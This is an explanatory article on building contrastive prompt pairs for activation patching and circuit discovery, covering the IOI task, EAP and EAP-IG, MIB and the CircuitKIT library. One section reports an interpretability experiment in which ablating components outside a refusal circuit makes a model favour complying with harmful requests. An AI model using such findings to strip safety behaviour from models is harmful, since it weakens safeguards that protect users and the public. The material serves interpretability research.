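# Using language models to write contrastive prompt pairs for circuit analysis

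## What activation patching needs from a pair of prompts

Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It aims to find the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and to work out what each part contributes. Researchers usually do this with activation patching, which means running the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, copying internal values from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. The two prompts are called a contrastive pair. People have mostly designed these pairs by hand, often with sentence templates, and for the same few tasks. More recently, some have tried to generate them using rules, language models, or agents, which are language models that plan and carry out a series of steps. Whether this can succeed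 depends on whether the pairs meet the requirements of patching, which are stricter than they look.

### Tokens, heads and circuits

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole words for common words and fragments for others. Each token becomes a list of numbers called its embedding. Each position in the prompt then has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer of the model adds to through attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions, so a name near the start of a sentence can affect what the model predicts at the end. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. The value that a component produces on a given prompt is called an activation. At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a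 logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than any other model. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Because all components write to the same residual stream, a later component can read the output of any earlier one, and each such connection counts as an edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is the subset of components and edges responsible for a behaviour, and researchers hope that this subset is small.

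### Patching one sentence

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). One way to solve it is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

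Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour with the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the contrasting wrong one. Here that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Take the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt, the one on which the target model (the model under study) shows the behaviour. For the corrupted prompt, change the giver: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer is now "John". Activation patching needs three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

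1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the stored clean value and let the rest of the computation proceed from there.

If the third run moves back towards "Mary", the component carries information that separates the two prompts. Repeating the third step for each component gives a map of where that information sits. To make the numbers comparable, Zhang and Nanda divide the recovered logit difference by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

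$$\text{patching score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the behaviour.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small on a pair of this kind. In the early layers, only the position of the second clause's subject mattered. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the final position, where the model makes its prediction, and no other position mattered. The experiment did not show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name. Nanda also found that the model has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", a more common token than "Mary", against a total logit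 difference of about 3. Running each pair a second time with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped cancels this bias.

Patching can also write corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this noising, call patching clean activations into the corrupted run denoising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. If a component responds only when two earlier components both send it a signal, restoring one of them does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If either earlier component would be enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising misses them.

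The logit difference ignores whatever raises both names equally, so a head that promotes every name in the vocabulary cancels out. Probability doesn't control for this, and Zhang and Nanda showed that it can hide components that work against the right answer, because once corruption has pushed the probability of "Mary" close to zero, no patch can push it noticeably lower. But the logit difference can mislead too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted model tends to assign the wrong name a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery.

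### Scoring every edge and testing the result

Patching 32,491 edges one at a time takes a run for each, and larger models have many more. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces all those runs with an estimate. It treats the metric as a straight line near the clean prompt. Writing $z_u$ and $z'_u$ for the output of component $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $M$ for the logit difference, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

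$$s(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial v}$$

where the derivative is taken with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The first factor is how much the edge's content differs between the prompts. The second is how sensitive the answer is to that content. Their product estimates how far the logit difference would fall if the edge carried its corrupted value, and two forward passes and one backward pass yield it for every edge at once.

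The estimate is rough. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and true patching effects (R² = 0.27), although EAP still did better than an exact search at recovering the known circuits on two of their three tasks. One cause of error is that the slope at the clean prompt can be flat even where a full change of activation would matter a good deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG (the letters stand for integrated gradients), which averages the slope over $n$ points on the way from the corrupted prompt's token embeddings $x'$ to the clean prompt's embeddings $x$:

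$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial M\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\right)}{\partial v}$$

Five points were enough in their experiments.

In both formulas, the score depends on the corrupted prompt. If a component produces the same activation on both prompts, the first factor is zero and so is the score, however much the model relies on that component. For example, if each prompt contains a repeated name, a head that signals only "a name has been repeated" will score zero.

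The same dependence reaches the test that a finished circuit has to pass. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt, give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value, and measure the resulting performance $m$. With $b$ for the full model's performance on the clean prompt and $b'$ for its performance on the corrupted one,

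$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

The corrupted prompt provides both the replacement values and the zero point of the faithfulness scale. Suppose $b$ is 3 and the circuit reaches 2. If the corruption leaves the model undecided between the names, $b'$ is about 0 and faithfulness is 0.67. If it reverses the answer, $b'$ is about −3 and the same circuit output gives a faithfulness of 0.83.

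### What each corruption can reveal

The pair therefore determines what the search is for. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same statement in Italian locates the parts of the model that track language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark. They also list several corruptions for the indirect-object task and the property each one traces. The table below applies their list to the sentence about Mary and John, giving the three names in the order they occur.

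| Names in the prompt | Right answer | What patching against the clean prompt can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (clean) | Mary | |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Identity and position of the indirect object |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Identity of the indirect object, its position being fixed |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Alice | Where the model holds the values of the names |
| Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether any name repeats |
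| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All components relevant to the task |

Swapping the giver, as in the second row, is a narrow change. The corrupted sentence is still an ordinary example of the task with a definite answer, but patching can't show how the model uses anything the two sentences share. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the whole mechanism, so they made the broader change in the last row, using three unrelated names in the same sentence frame. They did this because every ordinary indirect-object sentence repeats a name, so replacing activations with values from other such sentences would preserve the information that a name was repeated. When they replaced every head outside their circuit with its average value over the unrelated-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

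A third approach needs no second sentence. It adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, so it can corrupt any prompt automatically. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this approach with replacing the key tokens with similar ones. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise produced a sharp peak of importance in the MLP layers around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. The peak nearly disappeared under token replacement; across settings, it was two to five times higher with noise. The two methods also identified different heads on the indirect-object task. With probability as the metric, token replacement identified three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, while noise identified two.

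Zhang and Nanda also had evidence, which they called tentative, that noise was at fault when the two methods disagreed. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the output put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Swapping the names keeps that pattern but exchanges the roles. Under noise, the attention split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring the heads that feed the copying heads then repaired the answer almost fully after token replacement, but only about half after noise. Noise did not always exaggerate, since token replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement wherever possible, with noise as a fallback where the tokens will not line up. By 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise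 was no longer used frequently.

Even with token replacement, the heads that patching finds depend on which tokens are replaced. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the copying heads when they changed the second mention of the subject, but nearly every technique they tried found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, extended the point to a model whose true mechanism is known, a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Whether that edge counts as part of the circuit depends on how it is replaced, since setting it to zero breaks the program but filling it with the value from another input changes nothing. Three automatic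 search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit in this model, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined "true" by the kind of replacement that the methods used. On the indirect-object circuit, varying the procedure moved the score from the original 87% to values above 100% and below zero. They conclude that a set of clean prompts does not by itself define a best circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise treats the choice of corruption as consequential, and notes that realistic replacement values require paired prompts.

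This is a problem for anyone who wants a circuit to be a fact about the model alone. It is less of a problem if we treat the circuit as the answer to a question and the prompt pair as the wording of that question, but a person or a language model then has to choose the pair.

### How MIB fixes the contrast

One response is for everyone to use the same pairs. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) attach fixed counterfactual prompts (their term for corrupted prompts) to every example in four tasks: indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the existing ARC test. They hold the counterfactuals fixed because, they acknowledge, the counterfactual largely defines the task. The organisers of the community competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP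 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reused the same mappings.

Each indirect-object sentence in MIB comes with eight counterfactuals, which swap the two names in the first clause, change the giver, introduce new names, or combine these changes. To find circuits, Mueller and colleagues use the one they call ABC, which replaces only the second mention of the subject with a third name. Wang and colleagues had earlier used the same label for sentences in which all three names are new. MIB's ABC prompt has no right answer, and Mueller and colleagues observe that using a random replacement name changes the task from producing the indirect object to preferring it over that random name.

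The arithmetic prompts show that a template can target a specific feature of a prompt. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", one counterfactual changes the ones digit of the first number, another changes the tens digit, and another changes whether the ones column carries. The default counterfactual draws two new numbers. For the colour questions, some edits change the content (a banana for salmon meat, yellow for pink), and others change the format by moving the right answer or relabelling the options. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its study of multiple-choice questions, using one set of pairs that swaps the answer's symbol and another that swaps its content.

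Rules generate all these edits. MIB made only minor use of a language model. OpenAI's ChatGPT supplied some of the names, places and objects, and people checked them.

The benchmark results also indicate how much the pairs matter to a search. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues ran EAP once with counterfactual activations and once with activations averaged over the dataset. On their scale of distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75, the counterfactual version scored 0.03 and the averaged version 0.28. The gap is large, but the evaluation itself uses counterfactual activations and so favours circuits found the same way, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

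### The conditions for a good pair

The formulas and experiments above impose five conditions.

The target model must score a different answer higher on each prompt, whatever the prompt's writer intended, because the logit difference compares the two answers. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets in code, therefore runs its candidates through the target model and keeps a corrupted prompt only if the new answer scores above the old one. Corruptions that leave no right answer, such as swapping in a third name, meet this condition only in a weaker sense, because they remove the evidence for "Mary" without adding evidence for another name.

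The target model must show the behaviour on the clean prompt, because otherwise there is no circuit for that behaviour to find. GPT-2 small answers 6% of MIB's colour questions correctly and none of its addition questions. For one of their six tasks, naming the category a word belongs to, Hanna and colleagues discarded every prompt on which GPT-2 small only slightly preferred the right category, which left 198 prompts. A model that succeeds on the clean prompt may still fail on its partner. Qwen-2.5 0.5B correctly answers all of MIB's colour questions when the options are lettered A to D, but 52% of them when the letters are random.

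The prompts in a contrastive pair should differ only in the property under study, which makes them a minimal pair. If they also differ in something else the model might respond to, the pair is confounded, and patching cannot separate the effects of the two differences. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) requires that the prompts "differ precisely at the component of interest" and keep the same format and length. Hand-written pairs do not always meet this requirement. In the gender-bias task that Hanna and colleagues took from earlier work, the clean prompt is "The nurse said that" and the corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man". This changes the pronoun as intended, but it also replaces an occupation that carries a gender stereotype with a word that is gendered by definition. A component that tracks occupations could therefore show up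 in the results just because the occupation was removed.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, with matching roles at each position. Patching copies the activation at the ninth position of one run into the ninth position of the other, so if the corrupted prompt has an extra token before that point, the copied activation belongs to a different word. EAP and EAP-IG have the same requirement because they subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. Prompts with equal word counts can still differ in token count, since one name may be a single token and another two, and the division varies between models. Mueller and colleagues checked that every name in their sentences is a single token in all the models they test. When they compared methods for finding circuits, they left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of the arithmetic task because those models give each digit its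 own token. Some newer tools can handle prompts of unequal length.

Finally, the corrupted text should be natural for the model, meaning text on which its mechanisms work normally. The experiments with noise show what happens when it isn't.

These conditions conflict with one another. Relabelling the options with random letters changes only one property, but it makes some models much less accurate. Swapping the giver keeps the text natural and reverses the answer, but patching then can't reveal how the model detects repeated names. Using a third name as the giver reveals this but leaves the second prompt without a definite answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow edits for exploring and broad ones for confirming a finished hypothesis. They also recommend using more than one kind of corruption where the task allows it.

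### Why the work stayed on a few tasks

A template can settle most of these conditions at once. A sentence frame with slots for single-token names keeps length and format constant, the edit is a change to a slot, and the right answer follows from a rule. Templates work for indirect objects, sums and subject-verb agreement, but not for much else that people ask of language models. MIB's science questions, for example, are each worded differently and share no template, so Mueller and colleagues edited only their format and not their content. Patching on those pairs can trace where a model keeps the position or letter of the answer, but the science that determines the answer is the same in both prompts.

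Researchers' habit of reusing the same tasks reinforces the constraint, and they have sensible reasons for it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and explains that the answer is one token and easy to score, the template varies in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks because others had studied them extensively, and the other two because others had not. They remark that repeated work on the same tasks can reward progress on a narrow range of text.

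Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software library named CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call constructing well-formed pairs "the practical bottleneck" that has kept circuit discovery largely limited to its canonical tasks. Of the library's 13 discovery methods, 11 need a corrupted prompt for every clean one. The earlier toolkits they reviewed all leave the user to supply both prompts.

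## Corrupted prompts made by rule in CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT, a library Lexsi Labs released in July 2026, can write corrupted prompts by rule when a dataset has only clean ones. It uses standard tools that recognise names and parse grammar. Seth and colleagues built it for people who want to study how a model handles examples they already have, so generating a new dataset would not serve that purpose.

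The user starts with a table, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and writes a template whose slots name the columns. CircuitKIT fills in a template such as "The capital of {country} is" to produce one clean prompt per row. If the table also contains the data for corrupted prompts, a second template produces those. Otherwise, the user can pick a rule to generate them or switch to a search method that needs only clean prompts.

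### Rules that change the answer

CircuitKIT has ten corruption rules, five of which users can select by name in a configuration file. Three of these five (entity swap, token swap and role swap) are meant to change the right answer.

Entity swap replaces a name with another of the same type. In the clean prompt "The capital of France is", the language-processing library spaCy tags "France" as a geopolitical entity, and the rule replaces it with another entity that has the same tag, such as "Italy". The right answer changes from Paris to Rome, and the two prompts have the same length if each country is a single token. However, spaCy gives countries, cities and states the same tag, so a match on type alone would also allow "The capital of Chicago is". A sensible swap can also fail by leaving the answer unchanged, as when "Germany" replaces "Austria" in "The main language of Austria is".

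Token swap works on other content words. In "The film was great. The review is", a tagger marks "great" as an adjective. The rule replaces it with another adjective and checks that the target model's tokeniser keeps the new word as one token. Swapping in "terrible" changes the label from positive to negative, but "long" gives a grammatical sentence with an unclear label, because words with the same part of speech aren't necessarily opposites.

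Role swap exchanges the subject and object of a sentence. In "The dog chased the cat. The animal that ran away was the", a parser finds the subject, verb and object of the first sentence. The rule then changes that sentence to "The cat chased the dog", so the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". Both prompts contain the same words, so they are usually closer to a minimal pair than prompts made by the other two rules. But the event has to make sense in both directions. "The chef cooked the fish" becomes "The fish cooked the chef", which is unnatural text.

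Since a rule can fail in these ways, CircuitKIT lets users attach validators that check the new prompt's length, whether its label is consistent, and how much its meaning has changed. Before any search begins, CircuitKIT can also report how much the edits changed the model's behaviour on average.

### Rules that keep the answer

The other two selectable rules are paraphrase and distractor. A paraphrase of the first example might be "The capital city of France is". A distractor adds an irrelevant sentence, as in "Fish live in water. The capital of France is". The answer to both prompts is still Paris, so they can't serve as the corrupted half of a discovery pair.

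A paraphrase of the clean prompt makes a poor corrupted prompt. The patching score divides by the gap between the two prompts' logit differences. If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 2.9 on the paraphrase, the gap is 0.1, so a patch that shifts the output by 0.05 would appear to restore half of the behaviour. EAP doesn't divide by this gap, but the activation differences it uses would reflect the new wording and hardly anything about the answer. CircuitKIT's loader warns the user when a pair lacks a contrast, and one of its stricter settings stops with an error.

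Seth and colleagues use these two rules to test circuits that a search has already found. If a circuit accounts for the answer, its score should not drop when the question is reworded.

### Why unequal token counts break EAP

The EAP formula in the previous section treated a component's output as a single quantity. In fact the component produces one vector at each token position, and the score is a sum over positions:

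$$s(u \to v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_{u,i} - z'_{u,i})^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial v_i}$$

The symbols are as before, with $i$ marking the position. The subtraction assumes that position $i$ does the same job in both. Suppose entity swap replaces France with Kyrgyzstan, and the tokeniser splits the longer name into three pieces:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
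| Clean | The | capital | of | France | is | | |
| Corrupted | The | capital | of | Ky | rgyz | stan | is |

Each component now has five vectors for one prompt and seven for the other, so subtracting one full set from the other has no meaning. A program could cut both prompts to five positions and compute a score, but the score would be misleading. At position 5 the clean prompt has "is", where the model predicts the capital, while the corrupted prompt has a fragment of a country's name. Most components will produce quite different outputs for those two tokens. The gradient is also likely to be large there, because the model's answer comes from that position. Multiplying the difference in outputs by the gradient can therefore give a high score to a component that has nothing to do with capitals. The sum also leaves out the final "is" of the corrupted prompt, where the model would predict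 Bishkek.

EAP-IG has a further problem because it measures gradients at points between the two prompts' embeddings. With misaligned prompts, these points can mix unrelated tokens, such as "is" and "rgyz", rather than two countries, such as "France" and "Italy". The faithfulness test doesn't expose the mistake, because it also copies corrupted activations into the clean run position by position and so has the same misalignment.

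Two prompts can have the same number of tokens and still be misaligned. Role swap turns "The dog chased the alligator" into "The alligator chased the dog". If the tokeniser splits "alligator" in two, both sentences have six tokens, and any question that follows starts at the same position in both. But "chased" moves from position 3 to position 4. Seth and colleagues require the prompts to share a token count and a target position, which is where the model gives its answer. This pair meets that requirement despite being misaligned in the middle.

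### Dropping, padding or leaving the pair

CircuitKIT has three settings for handling pairs whose prompts differ in length. When a tokeniser is available, it drops these pairs by default. Seth and colleagues prefer this because it keeps spurious differences out of the scores.

The surviving pairs are a biased sample. Tokenisers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, so more of these pairs will contain names like France and fewer will contain names like Kyrgyzstan. If the model handles familiar and unfamiliar countries differently, the resulting circuit shows how it handles the familiar ones. The selection also varies with the tokeniser, so two models given the same spreadsheet may end up with different examples, and a difference between their circuits could come from the data rather than the models.

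Researchers who generate both prompts from templates can replace the pairs they discard. The program in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* writes a logic problem, corrupts it and keeps the pair only if a check finds that the two have identical structure. It makes up to ten attempts for each pair it needs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, discards pairs of unequal length in its subject-verb agreement and Python documentation tasks, and generates the prompts separately for each tokeniser. Replacing rejected pairs keeps the dataset at full size, whereas a fixed spreadsheet loses an example with each rejection. The dataset still favours words that the tokeniser leaves whole.

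The second setting inserts neutral filler tokens in the question part of the corrupted prompt, before a marked boundary, so that everything after the boundary lines up again. This saves examples but has its own biases. Because the two prompts now differ in the filler as well as in the intended edit, a component that reacts to filler can receive a score. Words between the edit and the padding remain misaligned. The setting lengthens only the corrupted prompt, so it can't help when that prompt is already the longer one.

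*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) gives an example of careful padding. It studies smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, using pairs such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The questions match in length, but the target model writes out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning is rarely the same length twice. The researchers therefore padded the reasoning and answer segments to equal lengths and standardised their closing phrases. They also inserted a fixed phrase at the same position in both prompts. They patched only there and at a few tokens of the final answer, because most of the remaining reasoning differed between the prompts. Patching the token that names the answer in the fixed phrase moved the output up to about halfway from one answer to the other. The researchers acknowledge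 that such controlled, synthetic pairs may not cover all the kinds of altered prompts and reasoning errors that occur in real use.

The third setting does nothing, which is reasonable when the user has already aligned the pairs or when the search method needs no corrupted prompt. With EAP, pairs of unequal length remain a problem. Another approach compares labelled spans of text instead of single positions, so the prompts don't need to be the same length.

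The length requirement can also limit what a study can investigate, as it did in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), which examines how models still reach the right answer when part of a prompt is damaged. Garg and Beck tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. They damaged the prompts in four ways: deleting words, replacing them with function words such as "the" and "of", scrambling the letters inside them, and adding irrelevant sentences. These edits deliberately keep the answer the same, because Garg and Beck wanted to find where the model repairs the damage. They patched clean activations into the damaged run and measured the change in the right answer's logit.

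Deleting words and adding sentences both change the token count, so Garg and Beck patched only the prompts with replaced or scrambled words. They excluded any of these pairs that still differed in length. In the early layers, patching had the most effect at the damaged words. In later layers, the effect moved to undamaged positions. That pattern may well hold for deleted words too, but they didn't patch those prompts, even though deletion was one of the two most harmful kinds of damage they tested. Their other analyses don't need matched positions and cover all four kinds.

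### Checks before the search

CircuitKIT can test whether a dataset suits a target model before using compute on a search. It runs eight core checks, plus extra ones for particular kinds of dataset. Several of these checks correspond to the conditions for a good pair set out earlier.

One check compares the token counts of the clean and corrupted prompts. Each corruption rule also specifies in advance how it affects a prompt's length, and CircuitKIT confirms that the pairs match. A third check requires the answer to be a single token, because the logit difference compares the scores of single tokens. An answer such as "Buenos Aires" would need at least two.

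The library also runs the target model to check whether it answers enough of the questions correctly and whether the logit difference carries a usable signal. It then checks the whole dataset for unbalanced answers and duplicate pairs. If nearly all the answers are "Yes", a component that simply favours "Yes" can look important. Duplicate pairs give a few examples extra weight and can make a circuit seem more reproducible than it is.

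CircuitKIT then rates the dataset green, yellow or red and suggests a fix for each problem. Green means the dataset passed the checks, yellow means the search may give noisy results, and red means the dataset is unsuitable. CircuitKIT also lists the search methods that are safe to use with the data. Each rating applies to only one model, because accuracy and token counts depend on the model.

These checks are useful and quick to run, but passing them doesn't establish that the pairs are minimal. Two prompts can have equal lengths, single-token answers and a strong logit difference while also differing in topic, tone and difficulty. The optional validator for meaning measures how far the text has moved, not how many of its properties have changed. To judge that, a person, or perhaps a language model, has to read the prompts.

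### The refusal experiment

Seth and colleagues tried the whole process on a safety behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their dataset was a spreadsheet with 334 rows of harmful requests, benign requests and yes-or-no answers. To find the circuit for refusal, they used the harmful request as the clean prompt, with "No" as the right answer, and the benign request as the corrupted prompt, with "Yes" as the answer. The metric was the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes".

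The benign requests came from the spreadsheet, so the experiment tested the templates, the length filter and the search, but not whether the swap rules can produce corrupted prompts. The filter kept 265 pairs and dropped 69, about a fifth of the data. It required only that the two requests in a pair have the same length, and a harmful and a benign request of the same length can still have quite different words at each position.

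EAP-IG then selected a large circuit, with 256 (70%) of the model's 364 attention heads and MLP layers. When Seth and colleagues set every component outside the circuit to its value from the benign request, the circuit recovered 85% of the gap between harmful and benign requests. Its score was 1.71 times that of random circuits of the same size and 1.44 times that of a circuit chosen by the size of the model's weights.

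They also tried hard ablation, a harsher test that sets the output of every component outside the circuit to zero. The logit difference on harmful requests fell to −1.55, so the model now favoured "Yes", even though the same circuit had seemed to explain most of the refusal under patching. This score was below the full model's score on benign requests by 2.61 times the gap between its scores on harmful and benign requests.

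Seth and colleagues conclude that finding the parts behind a safety behaviour is not the same as preserving the behaviour when someone alters the model. The choice of pairs may also have contributed to the reversal. Both prompts ask for a yes-or-no answer, so components that handle the format may have similar activations on both and receive low scores. Patching in the benign prompt's nearly identical values would then barely affect how these components handle the format, while zeroing them would stop them from handling it. If so, the reversal partly reflects general damage to the model, and we can't tell from the experiment how much. The metric also measures only the model's preference between two tokens, not whether it would write out a harmful answer.

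The robustness results need similar care. The circuit's score was unchanged to two decimal places when a rule paraphrased the prompts, and it fell by 0.05 under role swap. The alignment guard rejected variants with a different token count, so the remaining paraphrases were probably slight. The score would also have stayed the same if the rule had left the prompts untouched.

Seth and colleagues warn that their rules "may find nothing to change" in safety prompts or prompts for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests. For example, "Write a convincing phishing email" has no person or place for entity swap to replace. It is a command with no stated subject, so role swap has nothing to exchange. Token swap could turn "email" into "letter", but the request would still be harmful. For such data, Seth and colleagues recommend that users supply their own corrupted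 prompts. They leave it to future work to test whether automatic pairs carry a meaningful signal on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, or on established tests of truthfulness and stereotyping.

All results for this task come from one random seed, so they don't measure how much the circuit would change if someone repeated the search.

### Searching without corrupted prompts

CircuitKIT includes two search methods, IBCircuit and CD-T, that need no corrupted partner for each clean prompt. They avoid the length problem during the search and can use every row of a dataset.

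IBCircuit adds noise inside the model and learns how much each component can tolerate. As Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, define it, the activation $h_i$ of component $i$ becomes

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of that component's activations over a batch of prompts. When $\lambda_i$ is 1 the component works normally, and when it is 0 only noise remains. Training adjusts all the $\lambda_i$ together. One part of the objective keeps the noisy model's output close to the original output, and the other penalises the information that passes through. The components that end with the highest $\lambda_i$ form the circuit.

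No one has to write a corrupted prompt for this method, but the batch still serves as a reference point. Suppose every prompt in the batch repeats a name, and some head only signals the repetition. Its activation hardly varies, so noise with the same mean and variance is nearly identical to the activation itself. The model's output stays the same whatever $\lambda_i$ is, so the search is unlikely to keep the head. EAP misses the same head when both prompts of a pair repeat a name.

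Bian and colleagues also used corrupted prompts to test their circuits. For the indirect-object task, they replaced the names with arbitrary ones. For a task that involves completing a range of years, such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17", they changed the last two digits of the first year to 01. IBCircuit was better than the older methods at recovering the published indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, but worse than an exact search at recovering the published circuit for the year task. They suggest this may be because the year task has many right answers.

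In the refusal experiment, Seth and colleagues ran IBCircuit on all 334 rows without the benign partners. It kept 30,106 of 43,008 neurons, and the resulting circuit gave the right answer an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. But if the clean prompts were all harmful requests with the answer "No", as the set-up implies, a circuit that answered "No" to every prompt would also score well. Testing the circuit on benign requests would show whether it does this. Seth and colleagues didn't check whether the two searches chose the same components.

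CD-T, short for contextual decomposition for transformers, comes from Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. It splits a component's activation into two parts, a "relevant" part $\beta$ and an "irrelevant" part $\gamma$, which add up to the whole. The irrelevant part is the component's average activation over some set of prompts, and the relevant part is the deviation from that average on the current prompt. CD-T carries both parts forward through the later layers. To judge how much an earlier component $s$ matters to a later one $t$, it compares the sizes of the two parts when they arrive:

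$$R(s,t) = \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

The search starts at the model's output and finds the components most relevant to it, then the components most relevant to those, and so on back through the model. It needs no gradients and takes seconds.

CD-T removes the need for a matched partner for each prompt, but someone still has to choose the prompts that supply the average. Hsu and colleagues say that the method requires no manually crafted examples. For the indirect-object task, however, they used sentences with three random names, much like the ones Wang and colleagues designed to find the whole mechanism, so this experiment still relied on a contrast that people had devised.

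With that contrast, CD-T recovered the published circuits well. Across the indirect-object task and two others, its average score was 97% on a measure called ROC AUC, which is the probability that a head from the published circuit ranks above a head from outside it. Seth and colleagues got a very different result when they ran their own version on GPT-2 small. They compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published indirect-object circuit:

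| Method | Recovery under patching | Recovery under hard ablation | Published heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T's circuit reproduced the behaviour well on both tests, but none of the published heads was among its top 15 components. Seth and colleagues take this as a reason to report several measures, since the recovery scores alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

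Twelve of CD-T's 15 places went to MLP layers, which could never match the published list because it contains only attention heads. Hsu and colleagues had restricted their search to heads. They had also taken their averages from the random-name sentences, whereas Seth and colleagues describe their version as needing only clean inputs. Either difference could have changed the ranking, though including MLP layers doesn't explain why the three heads that CD-T did pick were all outside the published list.

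At the same sparsity setting, CircuitKIT kept 70% of the components in its Qwen and Llama experiments, which would be about 109 of the 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. A circuit that large could include many of the published heads below the top 15, so the zero in the table doesn't establish that GPT-2 small has a second, separate mechanism for the task.

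## Language-model labels for prompts of unequal length

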